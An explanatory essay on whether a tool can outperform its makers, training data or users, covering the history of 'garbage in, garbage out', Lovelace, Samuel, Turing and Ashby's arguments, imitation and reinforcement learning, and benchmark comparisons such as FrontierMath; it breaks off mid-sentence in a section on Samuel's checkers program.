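# Can a tool be smarter than its users or its training data?

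## What it means for a tool to be smarter than the people behind it

For about as long as there have been designs for computing machines, people have asked whether such a machine can do better than those who build it, supply its data and use it. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, recalled that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him whether the right answers would come out if wrong figures went into the machine. He wrote that he could not rightly apprehend "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question". He did offer a partial answer, which was that he could build his Analytical Engine, a planned general-purpose machine, so that someone could stop it midway, move its number wheels to other digits, and still get a true result from the next calculation. He thought this property useless because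 the wheels ought to be kept behind glass, under lock and key. Ada Lovelace remarked that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to perform.

### Garbage in, garbage out

Programmers later summed up Babbage's point as "garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO). The earliest known printed use is from 10 November 1957, in the *Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces the article, which describes the work of US Army mathematicians. One of them, the programmer William D. Mellin, explained that a sloppily programmed problem gives an incorrect answer, and that the machine cannot correct the programmer's mistakes because "It can't think for itself."

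Many accounts credit George Fuechsel of IBM instead. In a 2004 blog comment, Fuechsel wrote that he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959 while teaching IBM customers to use the 305 RAMAC computer, but he was not certain and ended by asking "Did I?" Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* traces how later accounts dropped this doubt. An anonymous Wikipedia edit credited Fuechsel outright in 2007, a book repeated the claim in 2010, and a Wikipedia editor cited the book as the source in 2011. Mellin did not claim to have coined the phrase, and Fuechsel may have come up with it independently, but the Hammond article is older than either date Fuechsel gave.

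World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that the phrase also appealed to a public worried about automation, because it portrayed computers as dumb beasts that needed intelligent handlers.

### Three claims in one slogan

Mellin's remark about programmers is a version of the maker claim, that a system can be no better than the people who design and program it. In July 1961 the *Los Angeles Times* quoted Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward making the user claim: "The system is only as good as the men who operate it" (quoted in Zimmer, 2005, *GIGO (1961)*). That October, a newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, used the same phrase as Mellin to make the data claim, reporting that the reliability of a data-processing machine at a naval supply centre depended on the quality of the information that went in. Present-day writers often make all three claims at once. Scientific American's *AI Isn’t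 a Solution to All Our Problems*, for example, traces the values in an AI system to the companies that produce it, the people who curate its data and the people who use it.

Each claim can mean either that mistakes by the makers, in the data or by the users carry over into the output, or that the output can never be better than what the makers could produce themselves, the data or the user's own judgement. Mellin's remark is about mistakes. The headline of TechRadar's *Google Gemini bias fiasco*, about historical errors in pictures from Google's Gemini model, is about a limit: AI "is no smarter than we make it". Evidence for one meaning is not by itself evidence for the other.

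A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than the engineers who designed it, or most of the people who buy it, could in their heads. Given 4,837 × 962, it shows 4,653,194 at once. So the makers' own skill at multiplication does not limit the calculator's. Their design mistakes can still carry over into it, because if the engineers had wired a circuit wrongly, the calculator would give wrong products to everyone.

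If a user who wants 4,837 × 962 swaps two digits and types 4,387 × 962, the calculator shows 4,220,294. That is the correct product of the numbers typed, but it is 432,900 less than the one the user wanted. The data claim holds here because the calculator has only the typed digits to work with.

The claim about users is more mixed. Someone who drops a digit and types 483 × 962 will get 464,646, and if they expected something near five million, they will notice and try again. Someone who multiplies when the problem needs division will get a correct product that doesn't solve the problem. The user's judgement about which operation to use and roughly how large the answer should be still matters, but they don't need to be skilled at long multiplication.

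Not everyone in 1961 accepted the slogan, even as a claim about faults. That December, W. E. Patton complained in a letter to the *Los Angeles Times* (also in Word Histories) that data-processing people had coined "Gigo" to defend their position, and that a proper system should have controls that secure the right result. An online form that rejects 31 February as a date of birth has such a control. It blocks one kind of bad input, though it does not supply the right date.

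The opposite danger is that users believe whatever a tool produces. A glossary of programmers' slang lists "Garbage In, Gospel Out" as a second, sardonic expansion of *GIGO*.

### Fixed instructions and learned models

For a calculator, "data" means the figures for the problem at hand. A system that learns also has the examples it learned from, and GIGO need not apply to both kinds of data in the same way. A wrong figure on the keypad ruins the answer that depends on it, but one wrong example among a million may do no visible harm. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) describes GIGO as the dominant maxim for preparing data, but reports that highly flexible models have reached state-of-the-art results on error-prone tables that had hardly been cleaned. Its theory grew out of one such system, at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, for predicting first strokes and heart attacks.

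A calculator follows fixed instructions. Its makers knew a procedure for multiplying and built it in, and they could carry out every step on paper, given the time. With a learned model, nobody writes down the procedure for the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), deep learning models (the kind behind today's chatbots) learn to accomplish tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions.

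A programmer can build a system that reads handwritten digits by training it on examples. Writing the rules by hand, such as that a 7 has a flat stroke at the top, is impractical because there are too many exceptions. Instead, the makers collect many thousands of images and have people write down which digit each one shows. These answers are called labels, and the images and labels together are the training data. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. At first its guesses are useless. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure compares them with the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the makers test the model on images that were not in the training data.

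The makers of such a system need to understand the training procedure, but they don't need to be able to write down what distinguishes a sloppy 7 from a 1. Human skill at reading digits enters the system through the labels, and so does human error. Even labels written by experts can be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, written and vetted by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, or 42% of the set in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These are test answers, so an error makes a correct solution count as wrong. In training data, the same error would push the model towards a false answer.

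In much of training, a model learns to imitate its sources, the people or systems whose output is in the data, by predicting what they would say or do. For an input *x*, such as a chess position or the opening words of a sentence, the model gives each possible continuation *y* a probability *p*(*y* | *x*). Training minimizes the average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the examples, which means giving high probability to what the sources did. If 70 out of 100 players moved a knight in some position and 30 moved a bishop, the best possible model by this measure gives the knight move a probability of 0.7 and the bishop move 0.3, regardless of which move wins the game.

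In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. As they note, a model trained to imitate people might not be expected to outperform them. They call it "transcendence" when one does, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) uses the word for any case in which an imitative model outperforms the sources of its data.

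A model's training data can also come from another model. In distillation, which is one kind of imitation, developers train a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it requires a teacher that already exists.

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores instead of example answers. The system tries something, receives a score, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects people's preferences between outputs, including their blind spots. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and programming, the score comes from a check on correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests.

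A verifier is anything that can separate good outputs from bad ones, such as the rules of a game, an experiment or a human grader. Proof checkers are among the strictest. A computer can check any proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, regardless of who or what wrote it. But a person or a program must first translate the problem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, the computer can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems. Of these, 50 came from an existing collection and AI translated the other 18. Epoch AI warns that these translations may contain errors.

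Developers of current chatbots combine these methods. They first train a model to predict very large amounts of text, then refine it with chosen examples and reinforcement learning. The people behind such a system therefore include millions of writers who never heard of it, as well as those who labelled its data, graded its outputs and programmed it.

### Better than whom, and at what

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that "super-human" can mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or all of humanity together. "Smarter than its users or its training data" is ambiguous in the same way. Testing such a claim requires choosing a task, a measure and a standard of comparison, then giving the tool and the people the same questions under the same conditions. The tool outperforms the standard if it scores higher.

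Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows that whether a tool counts as smarter than people depends heavily on the standard used. Epoch AI gave 23 FrontierMath problems to eight teams of four or five people, all strong mathematics students or subject experts, with internet access and four and a half hours. On the same problems, o4-mini, then the best AI system on the benchmark, scored 22%. The teams were not the sources of o4-mini's training data, but the scores would be compared in the same way if they had been.

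| Standard | Score to beat | In Epoch AI's contest |
|---|---|---|
| Average source | The mean of the sources' individual scores | 19% (o4-mini higher) |
| Best source | The score of whichever source did best on the whole test | 26% (o4-mini lower) |
| All sources together | The share of questions that at least one source got right | 35% (o4-mini lower) |
| Maker | The score of the best of the people who designed or programmed the tool | Not measured |
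| User | The user's score without the tool, against the tool's output with no corrections by the user | Not measured |

The gaps were small. With 23 problems, 22% is five correct answers and 26% is six. The 35% also needs careful interpretation, because the people had eight attempts at each problem and the machine had one. A problem also counted as solved if any team was right, even if nobody could have picked out that team's answer from the other seven. It is often fairer to combine people's answers by a vote, or by an average if the answers are numbers, and score the single result. A vote can do better or worse than the best individual. The share of questions that at least one person got right can never be lower than the best individual's score, and may be much higher. For example, two people who each know a different half of the answers score 50% each and 100% together. A model that scored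 60% would outperform both of them individually but fall well short of their combined score.

Scores on the benchmark have since risen a lot. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of the corrected version. Epoch AI had guessed that people would score 30 to 50% on the original.

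Video games give a starker case. *Rainbow*, a program that plays Atari games, typically outscored the "human baseline" but fell far short of human world records. Researchers usually put Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the baseline is 100%. *Rainbow* had a median of 200% across the games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports a median of about 4,400% for human world records on the same scale.

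Poorly measured human performance can also make a machine look better than it is. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found claims of superhuman language ability poorly grounded, and recommended training the human participants better and paying them more. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions and tools. That is a sensible baseline for the general public, but beating it is little evidence that a system can outdo the specialists whose work it learned from.

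The choice of task matters as much as the choice of people. A calculator outperforms its makers at arithmetic but can do nothing else, which is one reason people dispute whether being better at a single task makes a tool "smarter". People who do well in a law exam tend to have other abilities that a lawyer needs, so the exam is a fair sign of those abilities. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that this link need not hold for a machine, and that GPT-4's exam results did not show that it could practise law as a person does. A claim that a tool outperforms people at many tasks therefore needs a list of the tasks and a rule for combining the scores. It is much harder for a tool to beat people on every task than on average, because a tool with a higher average can still do much worse on some tasks.

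## The case that a machine is limited by its makers, its data and its users

People who think a machine is limited by its makers do not usually deny that it can beat them at something. Ada Lovelace expected the Analytical Engine to calculate more reliably than the astronomers of her day, and Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, regularly lost to an early checkers program he had written. Both still thought the machine contributed nothing of its own. The arguments about data and users depend on different reasons, and a reader can accept any one of the three arguments without the others.

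### The argument from makers

In 1843 Lovelace published an English translation of a French account of the Engine by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian engineer, and added seven notes of her own, lettered A to G. Classics in the History of Psychology, an online archive, reproduces the passages discussed here. Note G begins with a warning against "exaggerated ideas" about the machine. Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any new truth, and its purpose was to help people use "what we are already acquainted with". She also expected an indirect benefit, because people who had to recast mathematics in a form that suited the Engine would see the subject in new ways.

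The best-known later version of this argument came out of a quarrel. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had once thought much as Lovelace did. As Samuel recalled in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Wiener wrote in 1952 that the dangers of machines were merely those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. By May 1960 he had changed his mind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", citing among his examples a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer.

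That programmer was Samuel, who replied in the same journal, *Science*, in September. According to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, his core argument was that a machine is not a genie, it has no will, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. The argument runs as follows.

1. Apart from malfunctions, everything a machine does follows from its instructions and its input.
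2. People wrote the instructions, including any rules by which the machine changes its own instructions.
3. Whatever follows from what people put in was already there when they put it in.

So the machine originates nothing. The first two premises are hard to dispute for an ordinary computer, even one that learns, so an opponent has to deny the last one, that whatever follows from people's instructions was already in them.

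Samuel also wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. For example, a route planner built to minimise driving time might send a driver north for ten minutes to reach the nearest motorway junction, even though the destination is to the south. The planner's apparent intention to reach the junction comes only from applying its makers' goal and rules to the map and the driver's destination.

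Mark Halpern, defending Lovelace in The American Scholar in 2020, reasoned similarly about missiles. At a US Senate hearing in 1984, officials suggested that a planned space-based defence might have to fire before the president could decide, and senators were outraged at the idea of leaving the decision to a computer. Halpern thought both sides had misdescribed the choice, because the president would be making the decision whether he gave an order on the spot or activated a system already programmed with his orders. Halpern did grant that a program can make a robot do something its programmer never intended and finds horrifying. Tracing an action back to the programmer may settle who is responsible for it, which was Halpern's main concern, but it doesn't show that the programmer foresaw or wanted it. When Samuel refers to the programmer's intentions, he therefore implies more than the argument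 shows.

Some people who hold this view today think a model has no intentions to trace back to anyone. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, denies that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have beliefs, desires or intentions. Shalizi argues that when a user tells a model to be an agent, it only produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

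Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or regard human will as an illusion and human action as mechanical. Some of his colleagues readily accepted the second view. Burck reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, considered a person no more and no less determinate than a computer. They argued that genes program people at birth and that people's talents then depend on what they absorb from life. If following rules that came from elsewhere stops a machine from originating anything, it stops people too. So Samuel's dilemma is persuasive only to readers who already believe that human will is exempt from such rules.

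By 1964 Samuel was also making a stronger claim, that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than having that intelligence. He told Burck that his program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He thought machines might one day rewrite their own rules or design more powerful machines, but somebody would first have to show them how. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

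This stronger claim has not held up, as the handwritten-digit reader shows. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are unenthusiastic about the idea of machine minds, but in *AI as social technology* they accept that much of how language models work internally is obscure, and they compare the craft of getting them to work well to "alchemy". Evidently people can build a system without understanding the skill it acquires. The 1960 argument still holds, because it requires only that people wrote the instructions, even if they had little idea where the instructions would lead.

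### Two meanings of "put in"

Lovelace knew that a machine could produce answers that nobody had yet worked out. In *Letter from Ada Lovelace to Charles Babbage, 10 July 1843*, she asked him for data and formulae on the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many parts of mathematics. She wanted to show that the Engine could work something out "without having been worked out by human head & hands first". The example became the last part of Note G. It uses the formula

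0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + A₅B₅ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

in which the *B*s are the Bernoulli numbers, as Lovelace numbered them, and the *A*s are quantities that anyone can calculate from *n*. For *n* = 1, A₀ is −1/6 and the formula shrinks to 0 = −1/6 + B₁, so B₁ is 1/6. For *n* = 2, A₀ is −3/10 and A₁ is 2, so B₃ = 3/10 − 2 × 1/6 = −1/30. For *n* = 3, A₀ is −5/14, A₁ is 3 and A₃ is 5, which gives B₅ = 5/14 − 3 × 1/6 + 5 × 1/30 = 1/42. Each result goes back in as data for the next round, and the process can continue for ever.

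Someone who gives a machine this formula has supplied a procedure that determines every number in the sequence, including numbers nobody has ever seen, but hasn't supplied the numbers themselves. Samuel's sentence is true of the Engine and of his own checkers program if "put in" means supplying a procedure that determines the answer, but false of both if it means supplying the answer. It is a mistake to accept the sentence in the first sense and then conclude that the machine can't tell its makers anything they didn't know. That would follow only if they had supplied the answers.

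A machine still reproduces its makers' mistakes, as a miswired calculator does. One division in Lovelace's published table for computing Bernoulli numbers is the wrong way round (her error or the printer's), so an Analytical Engine that followed the table exactly would have produced wrong results.

Lovelace, who is often quoted as a sceptic about machines, expected the Engine to calculate more accurately than the experts whose methods it used. She wrote in Note F that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as people knew the series of operations, and that its value might lie in results that were "absolutely impossible in practice" for people to reach accurately. Her example was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had published about 295 coefficients for the Moon's deviations from a simple orbit, but their calculations disagreed about the sign of 14 and matched exactly in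 sign and size for only 101. She thought that some of the discrepancies might have come from the observations, but that errors in working out the coefficients were the more common cause, and that the Engine would remove these errors entirely.

Halpern, who thinks that Alan Turing failed to refute Lovelace in 1950, agrees with this part of her remark. He argues that a computer can do *only* what people know how to order it to do, but that it can do *all* of that. Every algorithm consists of steps simple enough for an ordinary person, but some useful algorithms have billions of steps, more than any person could finish. He therefore credits anything new that a computer achieves to whoever found the algorithm. This position is consistent, but it is about credit, and it gives no reason to expect a machine's answers to be worse than those its makers could find without it.

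The word "procedure" has to cover even more when a program learns. The makers of a digit reader supply a procedure for training, and the training produces the weights the program uses to read digits. Halpern discusses a program that learns to recognise cats, and concedes that nobody knows what it looks for. It might rely on a single pixel that happened to be on in every picture of a cat. He expects people to regard such programs as just more software once investigators work out what they do inside. He may well be right, and such an explanation would dispel any suspicion of magic. But if investigators have to discover how the program recognises cats, its makers supplied that method only in the sense that they set up the process that led to it.

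### The argument from data

A learned model also depends on its examples, and most of those come from people. TechCentral.ie's *Checking AI bias is a job for the humans* (2020) quotes the data scientist Hannah Davis's claim that "a dataset is a worldview". She means the worldview of the people who collect the data, label it and choose the categories. The categories limit even careful labellers, since someone who must mark every picture as "cat" or "dog" cannot record a fox. Datasets also go out of date. Davis found that ImageNet, a picture collection from 2009, returned flip phones for "cell phone", and she proposed giving datasets expiry dates.

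The argument from data adds a claim about training.

1. A data set carries the views, mistakes and omissions of the people who wrote, collected, labelled and organised it.
2. Training makes a model reproduce the patterns in its data.
3. The model has no other standard by which to tell a true answer from a common one.

It follows that where the data are wrong or silent, the model can be right only by luck.

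For the second premise, Shalizi points to the measure that training minimises, the average of −log *p*, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. Suppose 80 out of 100 writers in the data give the same wrong answer to a question and 20 give the right one. The average is 0.50 (using natural logarithms) for a model that matches the writers and gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, but 1.86 for a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. So training pushes the better-informed model towards the popular mistake.

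A model can still do more than recite. In Shalizi's description, it treats many different-looking contexts as similar, which is why it can reply sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in its data. The prompt also matters, because the output is a sample of the text likely to follow it. If the 20 writers who got the answer right also tended to write more technically, a technically worded question might produce their answer more often.

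Versions of the argument differ on how much imitation can achieve. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. In the leading recent version, imitation can achieve more. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have accumulated. A market price, for instance, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and buyers can act on it without understanding how the goods were made. A large model similarly condenses an enormous body of text and pictures. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier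 applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues hold that large models, unlike people, can't perceive a changing world, form new ideas about it and revise them as evidence comes in. They argue that made-up answers are endemic because the models have "no conception of truth and falsity", and that the models are least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their data. In their view, more data and computing power won't change what kind of thing the models are. Shalizi draws the contrast using the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person, and intellect, the stock of methods and conventions that intelligent people have left behind. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet use it every day. Shalizi thinks large models similarly offer "stored and accumulated intellect", and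 might make people smarter by giving them access to it.

None of these writers thinks a summary is worthless because it loses detail. Farrell and colleagues even suggest that large models could reveal patterns in human culture that no individual can see, and they see no reason in principle why a future artificial system could not seek the truth as people do. So by these writers' own account, a model can surpass any one of its sources. But they deny that the model has an independent way of finding out whether those sources are right.

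In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi argued that developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in rare situations in exchange for better ones in common situations, and that the model may give no sign when it reaches unfamiliar ground. Authoritarian governments that want to predict unrest also lack examples to train a model on, because they repress open dissent. False reports are worse than missing data. Under Mao, Chinese provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Better processing of the provincial reports might have exposed some inconsistencies, but looking in the barns would have been the direct way to learn how much grain there was.

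An opponent of the argument has to deny that a model's only standard is its data. In a note to his own essay, Shalizi mentions that developers can deliberately train a model towards something other than the distribution of its training text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already does this to some extent, and he thinks the possibilities are "huge". If a proof checker rather than human raters scores the output, it makes no difference how many writers believe a false theorem. Another reply is that the data may contain evidence about which sources to trust, for example if people who are right agree with one another while people who are wrong make different mistakes.

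The argument also fits language models better than some other uses of AI. Farrell and Shalizi say that concentrating on language models plays down other important uses, such as predicting how proteins fold. The training data for protein folding include laboratory measurements of molecules, which can be wrong, but not because a mistaken opinion is popular.

### The argument from users

Even if the makers have done their work well and the data are sound, somebody still has to give the tool a task and use the result.

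1. A tool works on the question or goal that someone gives it.
2. Its output is useful only if someone can tell whether it is good.
3. The person who has to tell is the user.

Therefore, what a user achieves with a tool cannot go beyond the user's own ability to ask and to judge.

Wiener, who rejected the argument from makers, gave an example of how much depends on the goal. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, it may make so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he realises he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery may be far better at making bottles than its owner is, but he still loses his money because he programmed it to maximise production when he wanted profit.

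Lovelace also saw a problem of selection. People could invent formulas at random and let the Engine work out the consequences, she wrote, but the results would hardly be more than "a kind of philosophical amusement". The results would all be correct, but no one would have a reason to want them.

Language models have made it easier to ask questions, since users can write in ordinary sentences, but Farrell and colleagues maintain that people still need background knowledge and ingenuity to get useful information out of them. They note that even models that write out chains of reasoning usually start from a dialogue with a user. Farrell and Shalizi warn that a model may give people radically different answers depending on their exact wording. A user who doesn't know the subject may not realize that a slightly different question would have produced a different answer.

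An opponent of the argument has to deny that the user must do the judging. Sometimes other people have already done it. Although Halpern insists that machines make no decisions, he thinks a missile defence system is too complex for any operator to improve during use, so the designers' decisions have to stand. Designers can work calmly, take advice and test the system, whereas an operator may panic. The operator's advantage is knowing the circumstances, and for a drone strike on a single target Halpern would leave the operator in control until the last second.

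In other cases the output is so easy to check that the user's lack of skill hardly matters. Someone working by hand might try dozens of divisions before finding that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but if a tool supplies those two factors, one multiplication confirms them. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors can be impossible for any person, while a computer can check them instantly. So even a user who has to judge the output may need far less ability than it would take to produce it.

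The argument from users is strongest where no such check exists. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from Simon's work on public administration. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, a US agency that created jobs during the Depression, had to choose between policies that would stimulate the whole economy and policies that would immediately help the unemployed. A language model asked to balance the two will produce a plan, but Farrell and Shalizi see no general way to measure whether it has succeeded. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off". The model may well forecast the effects of each policy better than officials could, but somebody still has to decide how much a quick wage for one family is worth against a faster recovery for everyone.

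## The case that a machine can outdo the people who made it

Samuel's 1960 argument depends on the premise that whatever follows from people's instructions was already in those instructions. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, had argued against a similar premise ten years earlier. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) traced the belief that machines can never surprise anyone to a fallacy. People assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences at once, so they see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

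Turing wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he did his own calculations in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage at two points in a circuit was the same, forget that this was an assumption, and be astonished by the result. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that finding something surprising takes such an act even when the source is a person or a book.

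This answers the critic's point about credit, but a machine can also surprise people because it is faulty, as a calculator with a loose wire does. Surprise shows that the makers did not know what the machine would produce, but it isn't evidence that they could not have done better themselves.

### Teaching a machine like a child

Turing's other reply to Lovelace has lasted better. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate about sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He thought it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped a child's mind was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

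The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The process should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

Turing proposed to do part of the teaching with rewards and punishments, much as reinforcement learning does now. But he noticed that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. So Turing wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in some language as well.

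Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will behave whatever happens to it, and so should not change. He answered that a learning machine has permanent rules that allow it to revise other, temporary ones, much as the Constitution of the United States allows legislators to pass and repeal ordinary laws. The makers write the permanent rules, but the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

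Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and that although he had taught one child-machine a few things, his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. The argument also has a gap. A pupil whose teacher cannot follow its workings may still be a worse player or mathematician than the teacher, so something else has to raise it above the teacher's level.

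### A chess player that looks no further ahead

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics, proposed what that something might be. He presented the argument at a conference in 1952 and published it that May as *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (Ashby, 1952). He considered a machine that looks no further ahead than its designer does, which was a harder problem than he had to take on. A machine that calculates ten moves ahead may beat a designer who manages three, but that would teach us little about the limits of design. Without that advantage, a machine can win only by judging positions better.

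His mechanism works like this:

1. The designer builds a machine that plays legal chess and judges positions by a set of rules.
2. A source of random variation alters the rules. Most alterations are useless or harmful, but the machine can now try rules that the designer would never have thought of.
3. The machine plays games with the altered rules.
4. It keeps the rules that win and drops the ones that lose, then goes back to the second step.

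Suppose a designer wrongly believes that a knight is worth as much at the edge of the board as in the centre. A random change lowers the value the machine gives to knights at the edge, and it starts to win 55% of its games against the old version, ignoring draws. After 100 games this could easily be luck, since an equally good player would win 55 or more about 18% of the time. After 1,000 games, an equally good player would win at least 550 less than 0.1% of the time. The change is therefore probably an improvement, and the machine can keep it without anyone knowing why knights are better in the centre. The method is slow, but the designer only needs to know the rules of chess and be able to recognise a checkmate.

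By contrast, some designers also supply the machine's judgements. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* describes a programmer who explicitly lists all the "good" moves, and acknowledges that such a computer can be no better than its designer.

In the discussion after the talk, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information. A table of random numbers contains nothing about chess, so it is hard to see how it could improve anyone's play. Ashby's position does not require the random numbers to add information. According to the introduction to a later reprint of his papers, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the published article holds that a machine's true designer is its human designer together with the environment that sends it information. In the chess case, that information comes from the wins and losses.

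Ashby was also arguing against an older claim, that living things must have had a designer. The claim rests on the premise that no mechanism can show more design than somebody put into it, which is false if a machine can use its own experience to improve on its design.

### Intelligence as selection

Four years later, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) extended the idea from chess to problem-solving in general. Ashby began by observing that producing answers is easy. A child doodling mathematical symbols might write the true and useful equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1. By Ashby's count it has 13 symbols, so if each could be any of 50 characters, it is one of 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³. But the child would just as happily write that the sum is 2, so he is not a mathematician. As he learns mathematics, he stops writing the false versions and becomes less productive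 but more selective. Ashby thought people admire geniuses for producing new ideas, when the rare ability is throwing out the bad ones. He pointed out that a kaleidoscope or the entrails of a sheep can supply any number of new ideas.

If intelligence is selection, the claim that a machine cannot outdo its maker becomes the claim that a device can select only what its designer made it to select. Ashby replied with a comparison from engineering. A medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys might have said that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. This breaks no law of physics, because he only lifts the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal supplies the energy to run the factory. Similarly, a gardener makes one selection when he picks a sieve, and the sieve then makes thousands as it separates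 out the stones.

Ashby measured the gain in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection when he decides to ring Green. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. The example also shows that bits don't measure good judgement. The secretary selected from a far larger set, but this didn't improve the choice of plumber, and somebody had already printed the right number next to Green's name.

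The Homeostat, which Ashby built, is a better example. It had four interacting boxes of components, each with a needle, and the aim was for all four needles to settle in the middle. The device kept switching to other combinations of internal settings until they did. Ashby had to specify the aim, but he didn't work out which settings would achieve it. He supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, and the device found ones that worked.

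He hoped that machines built on this principle might one day solve economic problems beyond any human intellect. People would state conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and the machine would search for a form of organisation that met them all. It would run most of its trials on a model, because testing policies on the real economy would take far too long.

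Even on a model, the number of possibilities could be too large to search. With 1,000 quantities to set and 100 options for each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the machine could settle each quantity separately, however, it would have only 100,000 options to test, and at one a second it would finish in a little over a day. The best case is a test that rules out half of the remaining candidates each time, because 20 such tests are enough to find one candidate in a million. Ashby thought that social problems probably break up into partly separate pieces, but he said that nobody had studied the question adequately, and he concluded only that success was "not impossible". He also left the choice of conditions to people, and a society could meet all three of his and still be a bad one to live in for reasons nobody had thought to list.

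### Samuel's checkers program

By then Samuel had a learning program running. He wrote his first checkers program in 1952, finished a version that could learn in 1955, and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. In July 1959 he reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program, with only 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

A machine cannot play checkers by working out every possible game. By Samuel's estimate that would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, and would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. His program looked a few moves ahead instead, usually at least three, counting each side's moves separately. It went further, up to 20, when pieces were about to be captured. Then it scored the positions it had reached with a formula:

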